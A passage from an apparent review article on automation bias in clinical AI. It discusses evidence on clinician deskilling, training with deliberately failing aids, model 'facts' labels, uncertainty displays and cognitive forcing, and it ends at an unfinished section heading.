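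A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues makes the timing explanation less certain, because its doctors also worked with and without AI during the same period. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), the study covered 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies. Doctors who already had high detection rates continued to improve in their unaided colonoscopies, while those with low rates showed no significant change.

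*Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial on that study, calls the results reassuring but notes that they come from a single centre and that the research team included developers of the AI. Doctors may also have improved through ordinary practice over the three years, which could hide a loss caused by the AI. The editorial states that the decline in Poland occurred especially among less experienced doctors, but every doctor in the Polish study was highly experienced.

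Beginners may never acquire a skill that an AI performs for them, though one small study gives some grounds for optimism. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors trained with AI to doctors trained conventionally, and found that those trained with AI later performed better independent colonoscopies. The study included only six doctors, so differences in individual talent could easily account for the result.

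The Polish study gives hospitals good reason to monitor how doctors perform without AI, but it does not establish that AI makes doctors lose their skills. A change of habit seems more likely than a lasting loss of skill, because detection fell so quickly and changed so little among the experienced doctors in Norway.

### The feedback clinicians lack

The physicians in the drug experiments learned what happened to every patient within seconds, but clinicians who follow an AI in practice often never find out whether it was right. If a radiologist and an AI both miss a clot, the patient may go home, fall ill later, and be treated at another hospital. If the AI flags a clot that isn't there and the radiologist agrees, the patient takes blood thinners and has no further trouble, so the treatment appears to have worked. An adenoma that a doctor misses during a colonoscopy may cause no symptoms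 for years.

Disagreements between clinicians and AI receive more attention than mistakes they share. In the pulmonary embolism records, 7.2% of patients had a second scan within 30 days when the radiologist and the AI disagreed, compared with 3.7% when they agreed. Re-examining doubtful cases is sensible, but clinicians who learn mainly from them will find out more about the AI errors they caught than about the ones they accepted.

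Even a clinician who learned the outcome of every case would gather evidence slowly. If 15% of the AI's positive flags were wrong, a radiologist who received seven flags a year would see about one wrong flag in that time. The Polish doctors each performed an average of 34 colonoscopies without AI in the three months after it was introduced. A fall of six percentage points in the detection rate meant that each doctor found adenomas in about two fewer patients, a difference no doctor could distinguish from bad luck.

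Hospitals could combine results from many clinicians and report them back. To be useful, the reports would have to include a random sample of cases in which clinicians followed the AI. Each case would need the AI output, the clinician's own first judgement and a reliable final diagnosis. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend auditing performance with and without AI separately, which would also reveal a decline like the one in Poland.

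The reports would also need to include the right comparisons. The physicians who tested the useless drug had all the outcomes they needed but did not compare treated patients with untreated ones to judge whether it worked. A radiologist who learns only that 88 of the 100 flags she accepted were right may feel reassured. She would also need to know how many of the flags she rejected were right, and how often she would have found the same clots without the AI.

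## Does training in AI reduce the errors?

No trial seems to have compared how often clinicians follow wrong AI advice with and without an AI course, so nobody knows whether such courses reduce these errors. The best evidence for any kind of training comes from engineering students who practised with an automated aid that sometimes failed. They later made fewer errors of the kind they had practised catching, but no fewer of other kinds.

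Training can take three forms. AI literacy courses cover what AI systems can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers. In practice with one tool, clinicians use it on cases that include its mistakes and find out afterwards which outputs were wrong. Teaching about cognitive bias covers mental shortcuts such as anchoring and how to resist them.

### AI literacy courses

The 20-hour course that doctors took before the trial by Qazi and colleagues clearly didn't fully protect them from ChatGPT's errors. According to the trial's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the errors were subtle, but trained doctors should have been able to identify them. The course may still have helped, but the trial included no untrained doctors, who might have done even worse.

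Comparing trials doesn't settle the question. An LLM raised scores far more in the other trial from Pakistan, where all the doctors had LLM training, than in the 2023 US trial, where some had hardly ever used an LLM. Training could explain part of this difference, but the doctors in Pakistan also scored much lower without an LLM (about 43%, compared with 74% in the US), so they had far more room to improve.

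*Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence of General Practitioners*, by Qunaibi and colleagues (2026), covers many more doctors but has a similar weakness. 326 doctors from 39 countries took a test of clinical decisions, then a 1.5-hour online course on using AI, then a second test with different questions. Their average score rose from 56.9% to 77.6%, and the share who passed rose from 6.4% to 58.6%. However, they could use GPT-4 only in the second test, so the improvement combines the effect of the course with the effect of having an AI. Doctors given GPT-4 without the course might have improved just as much.

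The researchers considered a control group impractical because the course was the doctors' main reason for taking part. They could have kept that incentive by letting some doctors take the AI-assisted test before the course instead of after it.

The doctors also finished the course more confident in the accuracy of AI. Their greater confidence is an improvement if they had underestimated that accuracy, but it could make them less careful when the AI is wrong. The overall scores combine the questions that GPT-4 got right with those it got wrong.

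*Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use of an AI-Enabled Early-Warning System* examined nurses at one Romanian hospital. Nurses who knew more about the rules on AI were more likely to follow the procedure for using an AI warning system. Those with previous training on these rules also followed the procedure more often, but this link weakened after the researchers adjusted for their knowledge. Training may work by increasing knowledge, or well-informed nurses may be more likely to seek training. Nurses who follow the procedure can still accept a wrong output.

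Doctors trained in AI can still benefit from other measures. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, AI-trained doctors scored 7.6 points higher when they saw accuracy cues alongside ChatGPT's recommendations.

### A lecture and a case for medical students

In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave a lecture on what AI can and cannot do to 185 second-year medical students who had not yet begun working with patients. The students then practised by ranking the possible diagnoses for a case, consulting a chatbot, and ranking them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 and stayed the same for the other 94.

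The students who did worst at first gained the most. They had the most room to improve, and some would probably have done better on a second attempt without the chatbot. All the students attended the lecture, so the exercise cannot show whether the lecture protected any of them from bad advice.

The students also rated how much the chatbot had influenced them. Those who improved and those who got worse both gave higher ratings than those whose accuracy did not change. Hayden and colleagues conclude that students did not appear to reliably distinguish helpful from harmful influence. The ratings are weak evidence for this, because anyone who changes an answer after reading a chatbot's advice will call the advice influential. It would have been better to ask the students how sure they were that each change was an improvement.

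The researchers recommend that teachers lead a discussion after such exercises. The discussion may well be the most useful part, since the 26 students who got worse could find out which advice had misled them and what they had overlooked.

### Videos about the pitfalls of AI

The closest thing to a controlled test of training in clinicians used videos instead of a course. Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, randomly assigned radiologists to watch either no video or one about AI's potential in diagnosis, its pitfalls, or both. Experts in medical AI presented the facts in the videos.

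The radiologists then chose a BI-RADS category for each breast in 15 mammograms. They could click a button to see a category that supposedly came from an AI, and eight of the 30 suggested categories were wrong. Both right and wrong suggestions strongly influenced the radiologists' answers, and the videos made little difference.

This experiment and a companion experiment on explanations together involved only 92 radiologists in seven groups, or about 13 per group, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. Six of the eight wrong suggestions were also only one category away from the correct one, which makes them hard to spot. Still, the result suggests that a general warning about AI may not be enough, because a radiologist who knows that AI makes mistakes still has to work out which suggestions are wrong.

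### Practice with an aid that fails

Experiments in Berlin compared such warnings with first-hand experience of failures. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) asked 24 engineering students to supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check the aid by clicking to see tank levels, flow rates and graphs.

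The experimenters told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, the aid also failed to raise an alarm for two of the ten faults during training, and the experimenters gave them feedback on which faults they had detected. In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly before its first failure.

| Failure of the aid during the test | Error rate after a warning only | Error rate after a warning and practice with missed alarms |
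| --- | --- | --- |
| First missed alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Second missed alarm | 22% | 18% |
| Wrong diagnosis | About three-quarters | About three-quarters |

These percentages are rough because each group had only about ten students, but the difference at the first missed alarm is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance. The students who had only received a warning did much better at the second missed alarm, probably because they had learned the same lesson from the first, but in a hospital that first miss could harm a patient.

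Practice with missed alarms did not help students reject a wrong diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which students who had seen wrong diagnoses during training checked later ones more thoroughly, but did not monitor the system more closely when the aid gave no alarm. People apparently learn to distrust only the part of a tool that has failed them. If the same is true of radiologists, training that shows them only an AI's false marks will do little to make them search the areas it left unmarked.

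Practice can reduce commission errors if it includes wrong advice. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) used a similar simulation with 88 engineering students and warned them all to check every diagnosis. The aid's first diagnosis was wrong for half of the students. At the end of the session, it gave all 88 a wrong diagnosis. Two of the 44 students who had already received a wrong diagnosis followed this one (4.5%), compared with nine of the 44 who had not (20.4%).

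The benefit may fade as the aid gives more correct diagnoses. When it had given five before the final wrong one, none of the 22 experienced students followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with six of the 22 others. After 20 correct diagnoses, two of the experienced students and three of the others followed it. These numbers are too small to establish a decline, but they are a reason to test whether clinicians need refresher training.

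Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, five had looked at all the information they needed and six had not. Four of those five seem to have looked without properly taking in what they saw. A rule that clinicians must always check the image or the blood results would not prevent this kind of error.

### From the simulator to the hospital

The engineering students had a big advantage over clinicians. They had practised diagnosing the faults by hand, and the gauges gave them enough information to tell whether the aid was right. A doctor who doubts an AI's reading of a faint shadow may have nothing comparable to consult. In that case, training could make her warier of the AI without making her better at spotting its mistakes.

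General wariness can do more harm than good. Suppose an AI answers a yes-or-no question correctly for 90 of 100 patients, and doctors accept 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones.

| Effect of training | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct decisions per 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90% | 60% | 85 |
| Doctors become warier of every answer | 80% | 50% | 77 |
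| Doctors get better at spotting wrong answers | 90% | 40% | 87 |

In the second row, the doctors catch one more of the AI's mistakes but reject nine more of its right answers. A study that reported only the cases with wrong advice would make this training look like a success. Training could realistically have this effect, given the steep falls in trust that *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes. Practice cases should therefore include plenty of correct outputs, and teachers should tell clinicians how much more common errors are in the exercise than in normal use.

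Learning about an AI's weaknesses doesn't automatically help people decide when to rely on it. *To Err Is AI!* (2024), an experiment outside medicine, tested a training exercise in which people debugged an AI with the help of its explanations. The exercise didn't improve their estimates of the AI's performance or make their reliance on it more appropriate.

Feedback does not always reduce errors either. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, people learned immediately how well they had done with an automated aid, but their trust in it did not follow changes in its reliability. Vinas and colleagues found that physicians kept believing wrong labels even though they saw every patient's outcome. The feedback in the successful Berlin training was more specific, because students learned which faults the aid had missed.

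Radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* believe that they learn a tool's typical errors by using it. One said that "we learn where it often gets things wrong" and that they recheck those findings more carefully. This is plausible for common errors, but a radiologist who sees one wrong flag a year could not discover a pattern. A one-afternoon training session could show her 20 mistakes that the tool made at her own hospital.

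Several medical papers propose similar training. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* proposes simulations with intentionally wrong AI recommendations, and *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* recommends teaching young pathologists about the limits of AI early in their training. The proposals are sensible, but they are supported mainly by evidence that AI can mislead clinicians, which doesn't show that the training would work.

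### Teaching about bias, and the NHS recommendations

Health Education England's *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in artificial intelligence (AI)-assisted clinical reasoning*, guidance for the National Health Service (NHS) last reviewed in April 2023, draws on interviews and published research. It recommends that training focus on helping clinicians recognise five biases in themselves:

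- automation bias
- aversion bias, which is similar to algorithm aversion
- alert fatigue, which is ignoring alerts after too many false ones
- confirmation bias
- rejection bias, which is dismissing an AI output without proper thought because it contradicts one's own judgement

Medical educators taught students about biases such as anchoring long before AI, often with disappointing results. Students can learn the names of the biases without diagnosing more accurately. No trial seems to have tested whether such lessons carry over to AI outputs. *Cognitive Tunneling in Obstetrics and Gynecology*, a review of how clinicians fix on one interpretation and miss others, recommends training clinicians to evaluate AI outputs critically, but they also need a way to tell which outputs to question.

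The list of five biases illustrates the difficulty. Suppose a doctor thinks a lump is benign and the AI rates it as suspicious. If she changes her mind, that could be automation bias, and if she doesn't, it could be rejection bias. Knowing both terms may prompt her to look again, but to decide, she needs the skill to assess the lump and some idea of how often the AI is right about lumps like it.

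The guidance also mentions other things that clinicians should understand or keep in mind, and the evidence for teaching them varies.

| What clinicians should learn | Evidence that teaching it would help |
| --- | --- |
| To recognise their own biases | Experiments show that clinicians make these errors, but apparently not that lessons about bias prevent them |
| To balance enthusiasm for AI with healthy scepticism | Weak: a video about both the potential and the pitfalls of AI made little difference to radiologists |
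| To consider whether a model suits the particular patient | Models do perform worse on some patients, but the benefit of teaching clinicians to check for this is unknown |
| That the absence of an AI flag does not mean low risk | Practice with missed alarms helped engineering students, while a warning alone left most of them unprepared for the first miss |
| How the timing and display of an output can affect their decisions | Presentation can change decisions, but the benefit of knowing this is unknown |

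The people interviewed for the guidance generally expected clinicians' attitudes to AI to be hard to change unless a tool performed badly or a clinical incident occurred. This fits the Berlin results, in which students who had only heard a warning became more careful after the aid failed. Clinicians might learn the same caution from simulated failures, without risk to patients. Hospitals could test this by giving half their staff a lecture and the other half practice with the tool's real mistakes.

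## Does telling clinicians about a model's limits change how they use it?

Telling clinicians about a model's limits may help, but the evidence is thin. In one trial, physicians diagnosed cases better when they saw a chatbot's general accuracy together with a rating of each answer. Warnings that an AI can be wrong have had mixed results, in studies mostly of people who are not clinicians. Many researchers recommend giving clinicians a written summary of a model's limits, but no trial seems to have tested whether this improves their decisions.

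### What a useful statement contains

Sendak, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users*, proposed a one-page "Model Facts" label, laid out like the product information for food and medicines. The idea came from a planning meeting, where someone asked whether a model that predicted, at admission, whether a patient would die in hospital could also help decide who should go to intensive care. A team had built the model so that doctors could discuss goals of care early with high-risk patients.

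That could be dangerous, because some patients have a low predicted risk only because people like them usually receive intensive care. In an example from 2015, a model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than others, because hospitals sent these patients straight to intensive care. An early fact sheet for a mortality model, in *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model*, therefore warns clinicians not to use it to prioritise patients for intensive care or to limit their treatment.

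A useful statement of a model's limits covers its intended use, the patients it was tested on, its local accuracy, its known failures, the date, and when clinicians should not use it. Here is a short one for an invented sepsis tool, with some warnings taken from Sendak and colleagues' example sepsis label.

| Section | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Name, place and date | SepsisGuard 2.1, Northfield General Hospital, March 2026. Next review: March 2027 |
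| Intended use | To warn emergency department staff that an adult may develop sepsis in the next six hours |
| Patients tested | 24,000 adult emergency visits to this hospital in 2025, 5% of them with sepsis |
| Local accuracy | Sensitivity 60%, specificity 90%. Of every 100 alerts, 24 are right and 76 are false alarms |
| Known failures | Unreliable until the blood count arrives. Catches only 35% of sepsis cases in patients having chemotherapy |
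| Do not use | For children, pregnant women or intensive care patients (not tested). After a first episode of sepsis. As the only reason to start or withhold treatment |

A doctor who gets an alert for a typical adult can read off a 24% chance of sepsis. She can also work out the risk when there is no alert. The tool misses 480 of the 1,200 sepsis cases, and 21,000 visits produce no alert, so about 2% of patients without an alert have sepsis. That is lower than the starting risk of 5%, but still too high for her to ignore a patient who looks ill.

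Sendak and colleagues leave the AUROC off the label because it doesn't help a clinician decide what to do about an alert. They also want every hospital to have its own label, just as hospitals keep local data on which antibiotics work. A hospital that adopts the model from elsewhere would need a new label, and so would a new version of the model.

### Getting the label read

Sendak and colleagues wrote that their label needed rigorous testing and was not ready for immediate adoption. They point to "Drug Facts" boxes as an instructive example of research on communicating risk. These boxes summarise a medicine's benefits and harms, and researchers have evaluated them in several randomised trials. Duke's innovation institute produces Model Facts sheets for its machine learning projects, according to *Accelerating health system innovation*. Clinicians elsewhere may have no such summary. *Requirements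 and key factors for the successful implementation of AI*, a European interview study, reports that manufacturers provide too little relevant information and that model cards, a similar kind of summary, are not yet widely used.

Clinicians may also overlook a label kept in a folder or on a website. Those interviewed for *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* wanted the information inside the software, available whenever they use it, and in terms they know from their training, such as false positives. One suggested presenting a model on the day doctors can start using it, to help them remember what they learned.

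Radiologists can learn a tool's limits quickly if someone teaches them. Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust*, gave 20 radiologists in the Netherlands a short tutorial on an AI that detects lung nodules, using three scans to illustrate its abilities and common pitfalls. The radiologists' average score on 11 questions about the AI rose from 5.7 to 8.6. Using the AI on seven more scans did not improve their understanding further, which is a reason to teach radiologists the limits rather than rely on them learning through use.

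Half of the radiologists also answered questions about the AI during the tutorial and received feedback. This made no significant difference to their understanding or to how often they changed an assessment after seeing the AI's recommendations. Everyone received some version of the tutorial, so the experiment can't show whether knowing the limits changed anyone's decisions.

### Three experiments with warnings

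Vicente and Matute tested much shorter messages in their experiments with tissue pictures, in which people lost the AI's help partway through. The AI was wrong about ten of the first 60 pictures. In all ten, one colour of cell outnumbered the other by only 60% to 40%.

None of the experiments recruited clinicians. The participants in the first were 175 university students with an average age of 18.5. The 198 people in the second and 243 in the third came from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for a small payment.

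In the first experiment, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third received no figure. The other two experiments used a general warning that AI systems can make mistakes and be biased. The third experiment also included people who read the warning but never had help from the AI. The table shows how often participants misclassified the kind of picture that the AI got wrong.

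| Experiment | What participants received | Errors with the AI on | Errors once it was off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | No figure | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning, no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

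Vicente and Matute conclude that developers should emphasise a model's error rate rather than its accuracy. The "20% wrong" group made fewer errors than the "80% correct" group, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Only the "20% wrong" group differed significantly from the group given no figure, and only in the second half of the AI-assisted pictures. They also cite earlier work by Kim and Song, in which people accepted fewer of an AI's recommendations after seeing either kind of figure, with no difference between the two. Stating the error rate is as easy as stating the accuracy, so the advice is reasonable, but the wording may matter less than giving a figure at all.

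The general warning clearly reduced errors in the second experiment but had little effect in the third while the AI was on. In the two experiments combined, warned participants misclassified about 24% of these pictures and unwarned participants about 32%. In the third experiment, warned participants still made eight times as many errors with the AI as people made without it.

One reason may be that none of the messages described where the AI failed. In the first experiment, the group given no figure later made the closest estimate of the AI's error rate (22%, against a true 17%), yet followed its wrong suggestions most often. A warning that the AI was unreliable for nearly balanced samples might have helped them more than knowing roughly how often it was wrong. Such a warning belongs under "known failures" on a label.

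The results may not carry over to medicine, where rejecting AI advice can do harm. In the first experiment, the messages did not noticeably affect participants' accuracy on the pictures that the AI classified correctly, but participants could classify those pictures well by themselves, so ignoring the AI did not make them less accurate. A doctor who becomes warier of an AI that is better than she is at a task may become much less accurate. The closest experiment in clinicians is by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, in which videos about AI's pitfalls made little difference to radiologists.

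### A benchmark figure and a traffic light

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* is a randomised trial that tested the effect of giving doctors more specific information. It came from the research group that ran the earlier trial of errors planted in ChatGPT's output. Seventy-two physicians with training in AI worked through six written cases and could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1 on each. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into three of the recommendations.

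Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test questions and, for each case, a number and a coloured light rating the recommendation. The researchers call these two cues a nudge. Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on average for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

In the registered plan for *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, three LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averages the ratings. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is above that but below 100%, and green only if it is 100%. For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 90%, ratings of 95%, 90% and 70% average 85% and produce a red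 light, while ratings of 100%, 95% and 90% average 95% and produce an orange one.

The trial cannot separate the effects of the two cues, because every physician saw either both or neither. The general accuracy figure might account for all of the combined effect, by making physicians more careful, or for none of it. To separate the effects, researchers would need four groups: one shown both cues, one shown only the accuracy figure, one shown only the rating, and one shown neither.

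The 7.6-point gain is also an average over cases with right and wrong recommendations. If the cues helped only in the three cases with wrong recommendations, they raised scores on those cases by about 15 points. Physicians might instead have gained partly by following good recommendations more readily.

The coloured light is closer to a second opinion than to a statement of limits, and the planted errors may have made that opinion look better than it would be in a clinic. Because the researchers inserted the mistakes, three LLMs reading the case afresh had a good chance of noticing them. When a misleading case leads ChatGPT to make a mistake of its own, other LLMs may well make the same mistake and approve its answer. One of the three raters was also the model that wrote the recommendations. A trial with an LLM's natural errors would be a harder and more useful test of the method.

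### General figures and signals about the case

A radiologist interviewed for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* complained that "the software will never say that it doesn't know." Telling clinicians a tool's overall accuracy does not solve this problem, because the figure is the same for every patient. It can help them decide how much to rely on the tool in general, but not which outputs to doubt.

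Developers can estimate how uncertain a model is about a particular patient. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) describes two common methods. In a deep ensemble, developers train several versions of a model and compare their predictions. If five versions put the risk of sepsis at 19%, 20%, 20%, 21% and 22%, they agree closely, but if they give 5%, 15%, 30%, 60% and 80%, the average of 38% is a poor guide to the patient's risk. In Monte Carlo dropout, developers run a single model many times, with random parts switched off each time, and measure how much its predictions vary.

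Suppose an AI answers a yes-or-no question correctly for 85 of 100 patients, while a doctor working alone would get 72 right. If she knows only these overall figures, her best policy is to follow the AI every time.

Now suppose the software marks 80 of the answers as confident, of which 76 are right, and 20 as uncertain, of which 9 are right. If the doctor can get 12 of those 20 right by herself, she should follow the AI on the confident answers and use her own judgement on the rest. She would then make 88 correct decisions, only three more than if she always followed the AI. That gain depends on her doing better than the AI on the uncertain cases, which are often hard for doctors too. Four of the confident answers are still wrong, and the display may make her less likely to question them.

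Confidence labels can also mislead clinicians. The AI that Ewals and colleagues tested showed its confidence in its classification of each lung nodule as low, medium or high, next to a percentage. "High" confidence meant a 38% chance of cancer for a nodule it classified as malignant, while "low" confidence meant a 94% chance that a nodule it classified as benign was harmless. A radiologist who looked only at the labels would think the malignant classification was more certain.

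### Do clinicians respond to displayed confidence?

Clinicians don't always respond to information about a model's limits. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, the system displayed how certain it was of each diagnosis. Clinicians' average trust score was 6.95 when its certainty was high and 6.96 when it was low. Trust varied far more with whether they agreed with the diagnosis, averaging 7.55 when they did and 4.8 when they did not. They may have judged the AI by their own opinion of the image and taken little notice of the certainty display. However, trust scores don't measure what clinicians did, and some may have checked the uncertain cases more carefully without reporting lower trust.

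*Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) describes a small test in which five medical experts saw images of blood cells with an AI's classification and an uncertainty score. Even with the scores, they agreed with wrong classifications in 12 of 30 responses. The researchers had deliberately included wrong answers with low uncertainty scores. Nobody judged the images without the scores, so the test doesn't show whether the scores made experts less likely to accept wrong answers.

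*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* summarises an experiment by Cao and colleagues on skin cancer screening. Participants relied on the AI more appropriately, and confirmation bias influenced them less, when the AI expressed its uncertainty as a frequency. People often find frequencies, such as "wrong in 3 of 10 cases like this one", easier to understand than probabilities, so the format is worth testing in clinics.

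Showing uncertainty can also increase trust. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed an AI's outlines of diseased tissue on spinal scans. When they also saw where the AI was uncertain, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and their average review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. They may have saved time by concentrating on the uncertain areas, but they may also have checked the other areas too little. Ratings of trust and quality do not measure whether they missed more of the AI's mistakes there.

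AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study of ten readers and 100 chest imaging cases, in which readers were more often right when an LLM was highly confident. The LLM's confidence may not have helped them, because an LLM is probably most confident about easy cases, which readers would often get right anyway. The researchers suggest that expertise may protect readers from persuasive but wrong reasons.

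### Alerts for patients outside the tested population

A model can give a wrong prediction with high confidence for a patient unlike any in its data. An "outside tested population" alert would warn the clinician about such patients. In the simplest version, the software checks each patient against rules taken from the label. SepsisGuard could display "not tested in pregnancy" instead of a score for a pregnant woman, or "waiting for blood count" during a patient's first hour. The doctor would not have to remember the label or notice that a result was missing.

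Rules like these cover only the gaps that someone has already identified. Another approach is to measure how closely a new case resembles the ones the model learned from. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) used a skin cancer AI with a "reliability score" of this kind. In one example, the AI rated a mole 98 out of 100 for melanoma, but the reliability score was only 11. Someone who saw only the 98 would think the AI was nearly certain and would not know that the image was unlike those it had learned from.

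All 418 participants in that experiment, members of the UK public, saw the score, so the experiment did not test its effect. It compared different introductions to the AI. One showed participants how a small change to a photograph, such as rotating or blurring it, could greatly alter the AI's prediction. Only this introduction reliably affected how closely participants' trust in individual predictions matched the AI's performance. The set of cases they saw accounted for much more of the variation than the introduction did.

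No trial in clinicians seems to have tested an alert that appears when a patient is outside the population the model was tested on. Clinicians could develop alert fatigue if one in three patients triggers the alert and the AI is usually right about them anyway. An alert that appears too rarely would make outputs without one look safer than they are.

*Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* describes a model for images of the digestive tract, tested on pictures whose resolution had changed. The model classified 68% of all the images correctly, and 85% of the quarter it was most certain about. Most of this gain came from recognising normal images. Even in the most certain quarter, it detected only 61% of the abnormal ones, compared with 46% overall. A doctor who trusted every "normal" result that came without an uncertainty warning would still miss many abnormalities.

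### Can information about limits cause too much distrust?

Information that makes clinicians doubt an AI can also make them reject good advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (Gomez, Smith and colleagues, 2024) provides the best direct evidence. In this study, 121 US telehealth clinicians judged eight possible cases of strep throat from a photograph and a description. They had the Centor score, a familiar checklist of symptoms, for the first four cases and an AI for the other four. The AI was always right, but the clinicians did not know this.

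One group saw the AI's sensitivity, specificity and predictive values beside those of a standard strep test. These clinicians agreed with the AI in 69% of cases, compared with 42% for the Centor score. Yet they rated their trust in the AI at 4.65 out of 7, lower than the 4.95 that all the clinicians together gave the Centor score. They also wanted a confirmatory test for 45% of the patients who did not have strep throat, compared with 30% when clinicians used the Centor score, so many patients would have had to travel to a clinic for a test they did not need.

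The accuracy figures may not have caused the extra tests. Clinicians who saw an explanation of the AI's answer instead of the figures ordered about as many tests, and no group used the AI without added information. The researchers attribute the lower trust partly to the Centor score being an established tool. The clinicians' caution may also have been reasonable, since the figures showed that the AI could be wrong and a throat swab is a cheap way to check.

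Clinicians are sometimes right to lose trust in an AI. In the lung nodule experiment, half of the radiologists also saw a list of each nodule's features, and their trust in the AI declined as they used it. Some noticed that the AI gave different cancer risks to nodules with similar features. Ewals and colleagues think the decline may have been appropriate because the AI was inconsistent. However, two radiologists had written the feature lists, and the AI had not used them to make its predictions, so some of the apparent inconsistency may have come from the lists.

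A warning can also be wrong about the model. Vicente and Matute cite a study by Gaba and colleagues in which people were less likely to trust a fair model when a message warned them about bias. A label that lists failures the developer has since fixed could do similar harm. This is another reason to give every label a date and a version number.

The same message about a model's limits may help one group of clinicians and make another less accurate. The dermatologists in the study by Küper and colleagues accepted the AI's correction in only 10% of the cases where they were wrong and it was right, so a general warning would probably have made them less accurate. The doctors in the melanoma study by Wies and colleagues gave up 44% of their right answers when the AI was wrong, so they had more to gain from a warning. A hospital could measure how its own staff use a tool before deciding whether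 to warn them about its mistakes or show them how often it is right.

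## Can the order and division of work reduce the errors?

Clinicians who decide before they see the AI output are probably less likely to follow it when it is wrong. Researchers have not shown that deciding first makes decisions more accurate overall, perhaps because people who do so also follow the AI less when it is right. Some researchers would rather give AI and clinicians separate cases, but then nobody may notice the AI's errors in the cases it handles alone.

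### Deciding before seeing the AI output

A radiologist who writes down "suspicious" before the software displays "benign" has searched the whole image without knowing the software's answer. The disagreement then gives her a reason to look again. If she sees "benign" first, she may never judge the image suspicious.

Deciding first is one kind of cognitive forcing, which interrupts a quick, habitual judgement to make the person think it through. Doctors used other kinds long before AI, such as checklists, a pause before settling on a diagnosis, and a rule requiring them to explicitly exclude an alternative. Cognitive forcing happens during the decision, whereas clinicians have to remember a lecture on bias when they need it.

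Some evidence comes from an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, described in *If I Had All the Time in the World* (Bach, Nørgaard and colleagues, 2023), in which 19 radiologists read X-rays with an AI. Those who entered a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's diagnosis took no longer than those who saw it together with the X-ray. They also found the AI less helpful and agreed with it less often, though less agreement is an improvement only if the AI was wrong.

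### An early experiment on cognitive forcing

The best-known test of cognitive forcing with AI, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), involved 199 US adults rather than clinicians. They looked at photographs of meals and had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions and explained them. For a quarter of the meals, it suggested replacing the wrong ingredient.

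Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think first. They had to click a button to see the suggestion, choose an ingredient before they saw it, or wait 30 seconds while the AI was supposedly processing the image. The table shows how often participants identified the right ingredient to replace.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
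| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing undid a little less than half of the harm. Participants followed the wrong suggestion 48% of the time with cognitive forcing and 64% of the time without it. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to think that deciding first works better than a short delay.

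People tended to do better on the meals the AI got wrong when they trusted and liked the system less. This could be a problem in hospitals, where staff may avoid or work around a tool they dislike.

Buçinca and colleagues also report that cognitive forcing mainly helped people who enjoy mental effort. This held for the complete task, which included choosing the best replacement, but the benefit for identifying the ingredient was similar in both groups (21 percentage points for people who enjoy effort and 17 for the others).

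### A trial of AI first and AI second

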